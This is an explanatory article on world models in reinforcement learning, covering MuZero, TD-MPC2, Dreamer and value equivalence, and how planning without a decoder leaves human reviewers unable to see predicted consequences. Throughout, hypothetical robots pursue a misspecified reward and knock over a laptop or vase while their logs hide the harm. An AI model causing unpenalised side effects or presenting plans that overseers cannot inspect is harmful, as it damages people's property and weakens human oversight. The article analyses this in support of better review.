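# World models without decoders: what they gain and what human overseers can no longer see

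## What does a world model predict, and what can a person review?

A world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from an action. It lets an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a simulated body in a physics engine, plan by testing actions in the model before taking them, so mistakes made while planning do no damage.

*World Models* (2026), a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, traces the idea of a world model to a control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber showed that neural networks could learn a compressed version of an environment, good enough for an agent to train entirely inside the model's simulations. The name has since spread to video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical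 Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that researchers do not agree on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score, the term has a narrower meaning. It refers to a function that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, usually together with the score for that step. These are the world models that agents plan with.

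### A robot crosses a room

Take a robot on wheels that must cross a room to a door. A camera on the ceiling sends it images, and each image is an observation. Its actions are motor commands. Its designers also give it a reward, a number at every step that scores how well it is doing: say 10 points for reaching the door and minus 1 for each second on the way. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The value of a situation is the total reward that the robot can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy. Four seconds from the door, with nothing in the way, the value is 10 − 4 = 6. (In practice later rewards usually count for slightly less than earlier ones.)

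Planning means comparing courses of action before taking any of them. Suppose the direct route takes four seconds and earns 6 points, while a detour around the desk takes seven seconds and earns 3. To work out these scores without driving either route, the robot needs predictions of where each motor command will leave it, which the world model provides.

The model could predict the next camera image pixel by pixel, but most planning agents use something smaller called a latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the situation. A network called the encoder turns observations into latent states. It often takes in several recent observations, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose encoder turns a whole image into 192 numbers, whereas a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288.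 Training determines what the 192 numbers represent, and no single number has to represent something a person could name, such as the distance to the door.

A decoder is a network that turns a latent state back into an observation, such as an image. Some world models learn by reconstruction, which means that training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce the difference between the decoder's output and the real observation.

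To try out a course of action, the encoder first converts the current observation $o_1$ into a latent state. The model then applies its learned dynamics $f$ over and over, each time to its own previous prediction:

$$\hat z_1 = \text{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The resulting sequence of states is a rollout, and researchers say that the model "imagines" it, because no real observation enters after the first. The planner produces many rollouts for many candidate action sequences and scores each one. In TD-MPC2, an agent for robot-like control tasks that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, introduced, the score of a rollout of $H$ steps is

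$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h} R(\hat z_h,a_h) + \gamma^{H} Q(\hat z_H,a_H)$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward, $Q$ is the predicted value of everything after the last imagined step, and $\gamma$ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less. Everything in this formula is a number that the agent computes from latent states and actions. Images play no part in it.

### Reviewing a rollout

Suppose a laptop's charging cable hangs across the direct route. That route still earns 6 points because the reward has no term for laptops. The world model may well predict that the laptop will fall, but the planner will still choose the direct route.

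A person could catch this if a decoder turned the model's predicted latent states into images for them to review before approving the plan. One image would show the laptop on the floor, and the reviewer would reject the plan. Without the decoder, the reviewer would get only a list of motor commands, a score of 6 and some vectors. The vectors might contain the prediction about the laptop, but nobody could see it. Inspectability is the degree to which a person can see what consequences a planner predicts before it acts. Removing the decoder greatly reduces inspectability here, even though the planner and its choice stay the same.

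Hansen and colleagues share the worry behind the example. They warn that badly specified rewards can lead to unintended outcomes that are hard to anticipate, and that giving a learned model control of physical robots can end in catastrophic failure without additional safety checks. They don't specify what those checks should be, but rollout review is one candidate.

These agents don't already have a step for human review, though, and adding one takes some thought. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an early planning agent that evaluates thousands of action sequences at every time step. It samples candidates, keeps the best, samples again around those, and after several rounds passes an action straight to the environment. Then it takes a new observation and starts over. No person can watch thousands of rollouts, so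 a reviewer would have to settle for the winning one, and the agent may still change that plan at the next step. Speed is another obstacle. Maes and colleagues report that their model completes a full round of planning in under a second. Review therefore looks more practical at selected moments, such as before a long or irreversible movement, than for everything a robot does.

The pictures also have limits. A decoder produces the image that the camera would record, so it does not show a reviewer what happens under the desk. The forecast has to be right, too. A rollout is faithful if its latent states match those the encoder produces when the same actions are carried out. A convincing picture of a future that does not happen could be worse than no picture, because the reviewer would confidently approve the plan.

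### Four families of world model

Whether a reviewer can see a world model's predictions as pictures depends on how the model was trained. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) classifies three current systems by whether their training uses reconstruction and whether it uses reward. DreamerV3, a successor to PlaNet, uses both. TD-MPC2 uses only reward, and LeWorldModel uses neither. TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel learn by latent self-prediction, which means predicting the latent state that the model's own encoder will produce from the next observation.

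MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari video games, belongs to a separate family, the value-equivalent models. These models give the same value calculations as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions, even if their other predictions are wrong. Like TD-MPC2, MuZero learns from rewards without reconstructing observations, but its original training did not require predicted latent states to match encoded ones.

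| Family | Systems | What the agent computes at each imagined step | Can it display the step as built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | PlaNet, Dreamer | Latent state and reward. DreamerV3 adds a prediction of whether the episode continues, and separate networks supply an action and a value | Yes, its decoder can produce an image on demand |
| Reward-driven latent self-prediction | TD-MPC2 | Latent state, reward, value and a suggested action | No |
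| Reward-free latent self-prediction | LeWorldModel | Latent state only | No |
| Value-equivalent | MuZero | Latent state, reward, value and policy | No |

All but the first of these families are decoder-free, meaning that their models learn without reconstruction and have no built-in way to display their latent states. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control, so they train TD-MPC2 to predict returns (sums of future rewards) accurately instead. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025), which builds on TD-MPC2, adds that recovering observations takes a lot of computation and that much of their content is irrelevant to control. For the robot in the room, the pattern on the carpet is irrelevant in this sense, but unfortunately the laptop is too if the reward ignores it.

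The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2, whose world model has no decoder, among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as motor torques.

LeWorldModel gives a reviewer the least to read at each step, because it predicts neither reward nor value. But its user specifies the task with a picture of the goal, so the reviewer at least knows what the plan is supposed to achieve. The encoder turns this picture into a latent state, and the planner looks for actions whose last predicted state is as close to it as possible. If the picture shows the laptop standing on the desk, a plan that knocks it down might score worse, provided the encoder registers the laptop at all. However, the score depends only on the last state, so it doesn't penalize anything that goes wrong on the way and leaves no trace at the end.

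MuZero's latent state only has to support predictions of rewards, policies and values. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, does not require the state to hold enough information to reconstruct the observation, or to match the true state of the environment. A later study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), describes the space in which MuZero plans as having "no direct semantic association with the environment state".

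A "No" in the last column of the table describes the system as designed, but researchers can add a decoder. Maes and colleagues added one to LeWorldModel after training, and *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports on versions of MuZero trained with a decoder from the start.

### What Dreamer's decoder is for

Agents in the first family plan without generating images of the future. In PlaNet, the decoder supplies a training signal but is not used in planning. Rewards are a function of the latent state, so the planner can rank possible actions without decoding images, which makes it fast enough to evaluate thousands of action sequences.

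Dreamer works the same way. Its model predicts ahead "without having to observe or imagine the corresponding images" (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019, *Dream to Control*). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, DreamerV3, which has an actor network that picks actions and a critic network that estimates values, alongside the world model. Both learn from rollouts of latent states, with a prediction horizon of 16 steps. When the trained agent acts, the encoder and the recurrent part of the model update the latent state, and the actor picks an action from it without lookahead, so deleting the decoder at that stage would not change the agent's behaviour.

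Dreamer's rollouts are just as abstract as TD-MPC2's. People can view them because Dreamer has a trained decoder, which anyone with access to the model can apply to any latent state. Hafner and colleagues demonstrate this with a 3D maze and a four-legged robot. They give DreamerV3's world model five real images and the full sequence of actions, and it predicts the next 45 frames without receiving any more images.

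Such a demonstration still falls short of rollout review. DreamerV3 makes no explicit plan before it acts, so a reviewer has nothing to approve in advance. The reviewer would have to start from the current latent state, run the actor and the world model forward together, and decode the result. All the parts for this exist, because the agent generates rollouts this way during training. But the predictions involve random sampling, so one decoded rollout shows only one of several possible futures, and a careful reviewer would want to see more than one.

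Not every model called Dreamer has a decoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two variants, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, that share its actor, critic and recurrent dynamics but have no reconstruction. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next observation, and R2-Dreamer aligns the current latent state with the encoder's output for the current observation. An overseer who knows only that a robot runs on Dreamer therefore cannot tell whether its rollouts are viewable.

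The decoder also matters because training with it affects what the latent states contain. Hafner and colleagues include reconstruction in training to make sure that the latent states are informative. For the decoder to redraw the room, a latent state has to hold some information about the desk and the laptop, whether or not they affect the reward. Designers who drop reconstruction lose both the display and this pressure to keep information about the laptop. They can train a new decoder later to restore the display, but it can't recover information that the encoder discarded.

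Many researchers see that discarding as an advantage. Yann LeCun, the most prominent critic of reconstruction, holds that predicting pixels wastes a model's capacity on irrelevant visual detail, and that prediction in latent space is enough. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but treats reconstruction quality as a good way to trace what a compressed representation has failed to preserve. This dispute is about what makes a good model. A person who has to approve a robot's actions also needs something to look at, and a model can be excellent for control without providing it. If an agent gains little from giving up the decoder, the simplest answer is to keep it. If the gain is large, designers will go on leaving decoders out, and overseers will need some other way to find out about the laptop.

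## How does MuZero plan without predicting observations?

MuZero grew out of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. AlphaZero planned with a perfect simulator of each game, so every position in its search was a real board position that a person could inspect. The search used the game's rules to determine the position after each move, exclude illegal moves, and end a line of play when the game was over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* explains that MuZero's search replaces the simulator with a single learned model, which handles all three without producing board positions.

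In *MuZero*, DeepMind's blog post about the program, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) defend planning without predicting observations by arguing that, under dark clouds, it is more useful to know that an umbrella keeps people dry than to model where the raindrops fall. This argument is reasonable as long as staying dry is all that matters.

The idea is older than MuZero. In 2017 the Predictron, a network by David Silver and others, learned an abstract model whose predicted rewards add up to the right value, although its internal states need not match real ones. It had no actions, so it could estimate how good a situation was but could not compare moves. Value Prediction Networks, by Junhyuk Oh, Satinder Singh and Honglak Lee, added actions and a simple lookahead search the same year. MuZero's designers consider them perhaps its closest precursor. MuZero differs mainly in that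 it also predicts a policy and uses a version of AlphaZero's search.

### Three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. In its notation $g$ is the learned dynamics, and $f$ (the letter for the dynamics in the general formula earlier) is something else:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ is the encoder. It takes recent observations and returns the first latent state, $s^0$. In Go, its input is the last 8 board positions. In chess, it is the last 100, because the model could not otherwise predict draws correctly. In Atari games, it is the last 32 screens and the 32 actions that led to them.

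The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. It is the only part of the model that advances the state in time, and it never receives an observation.

The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each action. In *MuZero Intuition*, Schrittwieser (2020) compares the policy to a human player's first guess at a good move after a quick glance at the game.

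Each of these latent states has 256 planes. In Go, every plane has the same 19 by 19 layout as the board, so a state has 92,416 numbers to describe a board with 361 points. In Atari the planes are 6 by 6, which gives 9,216 numbers. A Go state therefore has plenty of room for a complete board position, but a person can't read the state because the training objective never ties any of the numbers to a stone or a point.

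DeepMind's researchers write that MuZero's latent state, which they call the hidden state, has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", so the agent can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

### What the training loss compares

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a stored game. The encoder $h$ processes the observations up to time $t$. Then $g$ runs forward for $K$ steps, using the actions that the agent really took, and $f$ makes its predictions at each step. DeepMind used $K=5$ in all its experiments. The loss adds up the errors:

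$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)+\sum_{k=0}^{K}\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+c\|\theta\|^2$$

In the first term, $p^k$ is the predicted policy and $\pi_{t+k}$ is the policy that MuZero's search produced when the agent was at that point in the game. The loss is the cross-entropy between them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Although the search uses the same network that it helps train, Schrittwieser explains that it combines many value estimates and so produces a better policy than the network's first guess. The network can then learn to guess that policy directly.

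The second term compares the predicted value $v^k$ with a target $z_{t+k}$. In board games the target is simply the final result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target is the reward that the agent collected over the next 10 steps, plus an estimate of everything after that:

$$z_t = u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^{n}\nu_{t+n}, \qquad n=10$$

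Here $\nu_{t+n}$ is the value that the search computed at the later point, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.997.

The third term compares the predicted reward with the reward $u_{t+k}$ that the environment gave. Board games have no rewards before the end, so DeepMind left this term out for them. (The 2019 preprint starts the reward sum at $k=0$, before any action, while the *Nature* version starts it at $k=1$.) The last term, regularisation, has no target. It penalises large network weights $\theta$, and the constant $c$ sets how strongly.

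This loss has no term comparing a latent state with an observation, so there is no decoder to train. It also has no term comparing $s^3$ with the state that $h$ would give for the real observation three steps later. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* describes experiments that added both comparisons to the loss.

Later observations still affect the loss indirectly. The target $\pi_{t+3}$ came from a search that began with the real observation at time $t+3$, so anything on the screen could affect it. But the loss uses this information only as a probability for each action. Suppose the robot from the previous section drives through the charging cable and the laptop falls. If the fall changes neither the robot's best next action nor its future reward, every target is the same as if the laptop had stayed on the desk, so the loss doesn't penalize a model for forgetting the laptop or for keeping track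 of it.

### One simulation, step by step

MuZero chooses each action with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one node at a time. Each node holds a latent state, and each branch is an action. DeepMind ran 800 simulations (passes through the tree) per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

Suppose the robot chooses an action every second, either "forward" towards the door or "left" around the desk. As before, it is four seconds from the door and gets a reward of −1 per second and 10 for arriving. Rewards are not discounted, and all the numbers are invented.

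Before the first simulation, $h$ encodes the camera images into the root state $s^0$, and $f$ gives a policy of 0.6 for forward and 0.4 for left. These probabilities are the priors of the two branches. Suppose four simulations have run. Three began with forward, and their predicted total rewards average 5.0. The other began with left and has a predicted total reward of 2.9.

The fifth simulation starts at the root and has to pick a branch. It takes the action with the highest score:

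$$\bar Q(s,a)+P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1+\log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right)$$

$N$ counts how often the search has taken a branch, $P$ is the prior, and $\bar Q$ is the branch's average value, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. DeepMind set $c_1$ to 1.25 and $c_2$ to 19,652, so with only a few visits the bracket is about 1.25. The second part of the formula is large for actions that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits accumulate.

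Suppose values in the tree currently run from 2.9 to 7.0. Forward gets 0.51 for its value and 0.38 from the second part, for a total of 0.89. Left gets 0 for its value and 0.50 from the second part, for a total of 0.50, so the search chooses forward.

That leads to $s^1$, which the search looks up because an earlier simulation already computed it. The search applies the formula there too, goes forward again, and reaches $s^2$. It picks forward once more because that action has the higher prior. No simulation has gone beyond $s^2$, so the search has to call the model. The dynamics function $g$ takes $s^2$ and "forward" and returns a reward of −1 and a new latent state, $s^3$. Then $f$ evaluates $s^3$ and returns a policy and a value of 9, since one more second should bring the robot to the door. Each simulation calls $g$ and $f$ at most once, however deep it goes.

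Finally, the search passes the result back up the tree. For each branch on the path, it adds the predicted rewards from that branch onwards to the value at the end. The newest branch gets −1 + 9 = 8, the one before it gets 7, and the first forward branch gets 6. That first branch had an average of 5.0 over three visits, so its new average is (3 × 5.0 + 6) / 4 = 5.25.

When all the simulations have run, MuZero picks a real action according to the visit counts at the root. During training it often picks at random in proportion to the counts, to keep exploring. It then takes the action, receives a new observation and builds a new tree.

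The prior affects the search's speed, but *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that it also biases the search towards actions for which the learned model is more accurate, which partly makes up for the model's errors elsewhere.

### The log that a search leaves

An operator who saves the tree before MuZero discards it has a complete record of the search. After 50 simulations, part of the robot's log might look like this, where each row is one branch and "value" is the average total reward from the last listed action onwards.

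| Actions from the start | Predicted reward for the last action | Value | Visits | Latent state after the last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | −1 | 2.9 | 7 | 0.44, 0.09, 0.71, … |
| forward | −1 | 5.3 | 43 | 0.12, 0.80, 0.05, … |
| forward, left | −1 | 4.0 | 5 | 0.38, 0.77, 0.10, … |
| forward, forward | −1 | 6.6 | 37 | 0.15, 0.62, 0.33, … |
| forward, forward, forward | −1 | 7.8 | 33 | 0.91, 0.58, 0.36, … |
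| forward, forward, forward, forward | 9 | 9.0 | 30 | 0.90, 0.21, 0.64, … |
| **Can a person read it?** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The actions column is also readable, and it contains the plan, which is to go straight ahead for four seconds. The reward and value columns contain the model's predicted score for that plan. The visit counts show how often the search tried each action, and they also become training data. Forward started with a prior of 0.60 and received 43 of the 50 visits, so the policy target for this moment is 0.86.

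Suppose the robot's wheels catch the cable during the third second. That step's row has the same predicted reward as the previous two, and its value rises because the door is closer. If the model predicts that the laptop will fall, the prediction is somewhere in the last column. The first number there jumps from 0.15 to 0.91, but a reader can't tell whether that has anything to do with the laptop.

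A better reward function would only partly help. If the designers had set a penalty of 50 for broken equipment, and the model had learned it, the predicted reward in that row would be −51. A reviewer would then know that the model predicts a large penalty in the third second, but not what causes it. The planner would also avoid the route. The log is therefore least informative about harms the designers forgot to include in the reward, which are the ones the reviewer is there to catch.

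A Go player reading a log of MuZero's search can play out the listed moves on a board. This produces the positions that follow from the rules, which may differ from what the model predicted. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy network having learned to give illegal moves very low probability, and the search can continue past the end of the game. A line in the log might therefore contain moves that no real game allows.

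Existing software can draw search trees of this kind. Google DeepMind's open-source library *Mctx* implements the searches of AlphaZero and MuZero, and the Python package pymdp has a function that turns an Mctx search tree into a diagram. The diagram's labels include the actions on the branches and the predicted rewards at the nodes. Printing the latent states as well would not help much, because the search for one move in Go can produce up to 801 of them, containing about 74 million numbers in total.

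### What MuZero achieved

DeepMind tested MuZero on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games. Without knowing the rules, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go, while using less computation for each position in the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that its strength in Go rose by more than 1,000 Elo points when they raised the time per move from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds. They compare this to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. AlphaZero, which has a perfect simulator, improved at almost the same rate. This is strong evidence that a model can support deep planning in a game that demands exact calculation without ever predicting the board position.

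Atari scores use a scale on which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%. The previous best agent, R2D2, which learns without a model, had a median of 1,921% and a mean of 4,025%. MuZero beat it in 42 games. With only 200 million frames per game, a variant that re-runs its search on old games reached a median of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier agent.

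These were records in 2019, but scores varied widely between games. MuZero scored 28,487% in Time Pilot and zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 points. Results also differed between training runs. The supplement to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* gives an average of 237,394 points over ten runs of Q*bert, with a standard deviation of 193,266, while the main results list 72,276.

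Planning mattered less in Atari than in Go. Running more simulations per move improved a trained agent only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. DeepMind's researchers suggest that the learned model may be less accurate in Atari. MuZero even played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without looking ahead. In that mode the log would be almost empty, even in its readable columns. Much of what determines the agent's behaviour is in the policy network, which was trained on the results of earlier searches.

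Other researchers soon extended MuZero. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (2023) lists versions for environments with chance events and for complex action spaces, as well as EfficientZero, which exceeded average human performance on Atari after two hours of play. It also mentions a commercial use outside games, compressing video streams.

None of the original experiments isolates the effect of not predicting observations. MuZero beat SimPLe, an agent whose model does predict future screens, in every Atari game where DeepMind could compare them. But the two differ in many other ways, including how they plan and how much they train, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap. The experiments also didn't include a version of MuZero that reconstructs the screen. They show that an agent can play this well without predicting observations, but not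 whether it would have played worse with a decoder. According to *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, later researchers who added a decoder found little change in performance.

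## What may a value-equivalent model leave out?

MuZero's loss measures only errors in predicted rewards, values and policies, so two models that predict very different futures can have equally low loss. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out which differences between models have no effect on planning. They argue that because a model has limited capacity, designers should devote it to what the planner will use.

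### A delivery and a vase

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel to a door. It earns 10 points on delivery and nothing for anything else, and each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by γ = 0.9. The direct route takes two steps, and the robot knocks over a vase on the first one. The detour takes three steps and avoids the vase. A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase.

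Planners work out values with a calculation called the Bellman update. It starts from a function $v$ that gives every state a number, and a policy $\pi$. For each state $s$, it returns the expected reward for one step plus the discounted $v$ of wherever that step leads:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. Repeating the update from any starting function brings the estimates ever closer to the policy's true values, $v_\pi$.

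Let $v$ be the value of heading for the door by the quickest route. It is 10 when the robot is one step from the door and 9 when it is two steps away. Suppose a model reverses what happens to the vase, predicting that the direct route spares it and the detour breaks it.

| First step | State it leads to | Reward | $v$ of that state | Bellman update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, in reality | One step from the door, vase broken | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
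| Direct, in the model | One step from the door, vase whole | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Detour, in reality | Two steps from the door, vase whole | 0 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Detour, in the model | Two steps from the door, vase broken | 0 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

The model is wrong about the vase on both routes. All its updates are still correct, and the planner picks the direct route, as it would with a perfect model. A decoder would make things worse here, because it would show the reviewer an intact vase at the end of the direct route.

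To define value equivalence, Grimm and colleagues first choose some policies, collected in a set $\Pi$, and some functions, collected in a set $\mathcal{V}$. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same update for every pairing of a chosen policy with a chosen function:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

The tilde marks the update calculated with the second model. Equivalence always depends on the set of policies and the set of functions. The backwards model is equivalent to reality for the two routes and the function $v$ in the table, but it might not be for other policies or functions.

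*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a maze in which an agent is rewarded only for reaching the exit. The best achievable value of a square then depends only on its distance from the exit. A model could confuse any two squares at the same distance and still get these values right. Designers still rely on this freedom. *VPFlow* (2026), which describes a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, cites value equivalence as the reason its model's predictions don't have to match the real future states, as long as they have the same value for the goal.

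### How the choice of functions narrows the class

The backwards model is no longer equivalent to reality if $\mathcal{V}$ also contains a function $u$ that is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole. For the direct route, the real update is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the model gives 0.

Adding a policy to $\Pi$ or a function to $\mathcal{V}$ adds conditions that a model has to meet, so it can only remove models from the class. The true model always stays because it meets every condition. If $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ contain all policies and all functions, it is the only model left. In that case, $\mathcal{V}$ includes, for each state, a function that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. Once the reward is known, updating such a function reveals the probability of reaching that state, just as $u$ revealed the broken vase, so a model that meets every condition must have every probability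 right.

Proposition 2 of the 2020 paper puts a limit on how much freedom remains along the way. It assumes a finite number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and actions $|\mathcal{A}|$, and a known reward, so that only the transition probabilities are left to learn. For $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the dimension of the class, which is roughly the number of probabilities that a model can still vary freely, is at most

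$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\right)$$

"Independent" means that no function is a weighted sum of the others. A weighted sum would add no new condition, because its update follows from the updates of the functions being summed. The requirement is similar for policies, but the weights may differ from state to state.

With 10 states and 4 actions, a model needs a probability for each of the 10 possible next states in each of the 40 state-action pairs. The 10 probabilities for each pair add up to 1, so only 9 are free, and the unconstrained dimension is 9 × 40 = 360. With four independent policies, enough to test every action, the bound is 10 × (40 − 4k).

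| Independent functions, k | Bound on the dimension |
|---|---|
| 1 | 360 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 0 |

The bound in the first row ignores the rule that probabilities add up to 1, so one function appears to achieve nothing. If we include that rule, one function whose value differs between states leaves at most 320 dimensions. With five functions the bound still allows 200, and with ten the true model is the only one left. With a single policy, however, the bound is 300 even for ten functions, because one policy can't reveal what every action does.

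This freedom is useful when a model is too small to describe everything. Grimm and colleagues tested it in a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the size of the models and trained some for value equivalence and others by maximum likelihood, the standard method, which trains a model to give high probability to the transitions that occurred. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the size limits were tight. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as correct about values even where it is wrong about the full distribution of observations. The model could therefore be wrong about observations that an overseer would care about.

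Grimm and colleagues also conjecture that MuZero can be understood as learning a value-equivalent model. Of the five systems they compare, which include the Predictron and Value Prediction Networks, only MuZero uses both many policies and many functions, and they think this may explain why it performs better. A larger set of functions also means the model can leave out less. But MuZero's functions come from its predictions of values and policies, so they include nothing like $u$ unless the vase affects the robot's reward or its choice of action.

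### Proper value equivalence

With a reward that counts only delivery, neither route has a value that depends on the vase. The function $u$ therefore isn't the value of either, and a planner comparing the two would never need it. In a follow-up, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, drop such functions from the test. They apply the Bellman update $k$ times instead of once, and let $k$ grow without limit. The starting function then stops mattering, and only the policies' values remain. A model is a proper value-equivalent model for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

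$$\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of $\pi$ according to the model.

This class often contains many models even if $\Pi$ includes every possible policy. They can differ from reality in surprising ways. Take a world with two states, A and B, that always alternate. Leaving A earns 1 point, leaving B earns nothing, and γ is 0.5. The value of A is 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 and so on, which adds up to 4/3, and the value of B is half that, 2/3. Now take a model in which nothing ever moves. A stays A and earns 2/3 of a point at every step, while B stays B and earns 1/3. The values are again 4/3 and 2/3. Grimm and colleagues use larger rings of this kind in their proofs. (In Atari, MuZero's loss would penalise this model, because it also compares each predicted reward with the real one.)

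They also trained proper value-equivalent models of the four-room grid and picked one at random. In a rollout of the best policy, this model made many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. Its errors cancel out, so every policy still has the right value. A decoded rollout from such a model would look impossible, which might at least make a reviewer suspicious. The vase example is more dangerous because its false picture is plausible.

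Their Proposition 3 is a general version of the vase example. Suppose each state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the values of all the policies in $\Pi$ depend only on $x$. Then a model can predict the same $y$ forever, whatever happens, and still give every policy in $\Pi$ the right value. In the example, $x$ is the robot's position and $y$ is the condition of the vase, so a model in which vases never break can still get these values right.

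However, a model may have to represent something because a policy in $\Pi$ reacts to it. Suppose $\Pi$ also includes the policy "take the direct route, but stop for good if the vase is broken". In reality the robot breaks the vase, stops and earns nothing, so the policy's value at the start is 0. The model with the unbreakable vase gives it a value of 9. A value-equivalent model for this policy has to predict the breakage, even though the reward function doesn't depend on the vase.

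Proper value equivalence comes with a guarantee about optimal policies, meaning those that earn the most reward. If a model gives the right value for every deterministic policy (one that always chooses the same action in the same state), then a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in reality. For the robot, the optimal policy is to take the route through the vase.

### How closely MuZero fits the theory

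Grimm and colleagues connect MuZero to this theory through a simplified version of its loss:

$$\ell(s_t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[(z_{t+k}-v^k)^2+(u_{t+k}-r^k)^2\right]$$

As in MuZero's full loss, $z$ and $u$ are the value target and the real reward, and $v^k$ and $r^k$ are the model's predictions after $k$ imagined steps. They prove that, for some constant $C$, and with $\mathbb{E}$ standing for the average over the states that the policy visits,

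$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}[\ell(s_t)]\;\ge\;\left\|v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi\right\|^2$$

The right-hand side measures how much the policy's true values change after $K$ updates with the model. It is zero if the model is proper value-equivalent for that policy. Reducing MuZero's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on this error.

The proof replaces MuZero's cross-entropy with squared errors, leaves out the policy term, and treats the search's value estimates as the network's own. It also assumes that the worst error in the value estimates is never too many times larger than the typical one. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that this skips many details of MuZero. The missing policy term matters in the vase example because, once a robot has learned to stop at broken vases, the model's policy targets depend on whether a vase is broken.

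The result also covers only the policy the agent is following, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires the right values for every deterministic policy. To narrow this gap, Grimm and colleagues had MuZero store some of its earlier policies and trained the model to predict the values of those policies too. This raised the median score on the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount over an unmodified version. Both versions trained on 500 million frames, compared with 20 billion for the full-scale MuZero.

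### When outcomes are random

The inequality is less informative when the environment is random. Outcomes then vary around their average, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero, and the upper bound on its error stays high. We therefore can't use the inequality to tell whether the model with the lowest loss is a good one.

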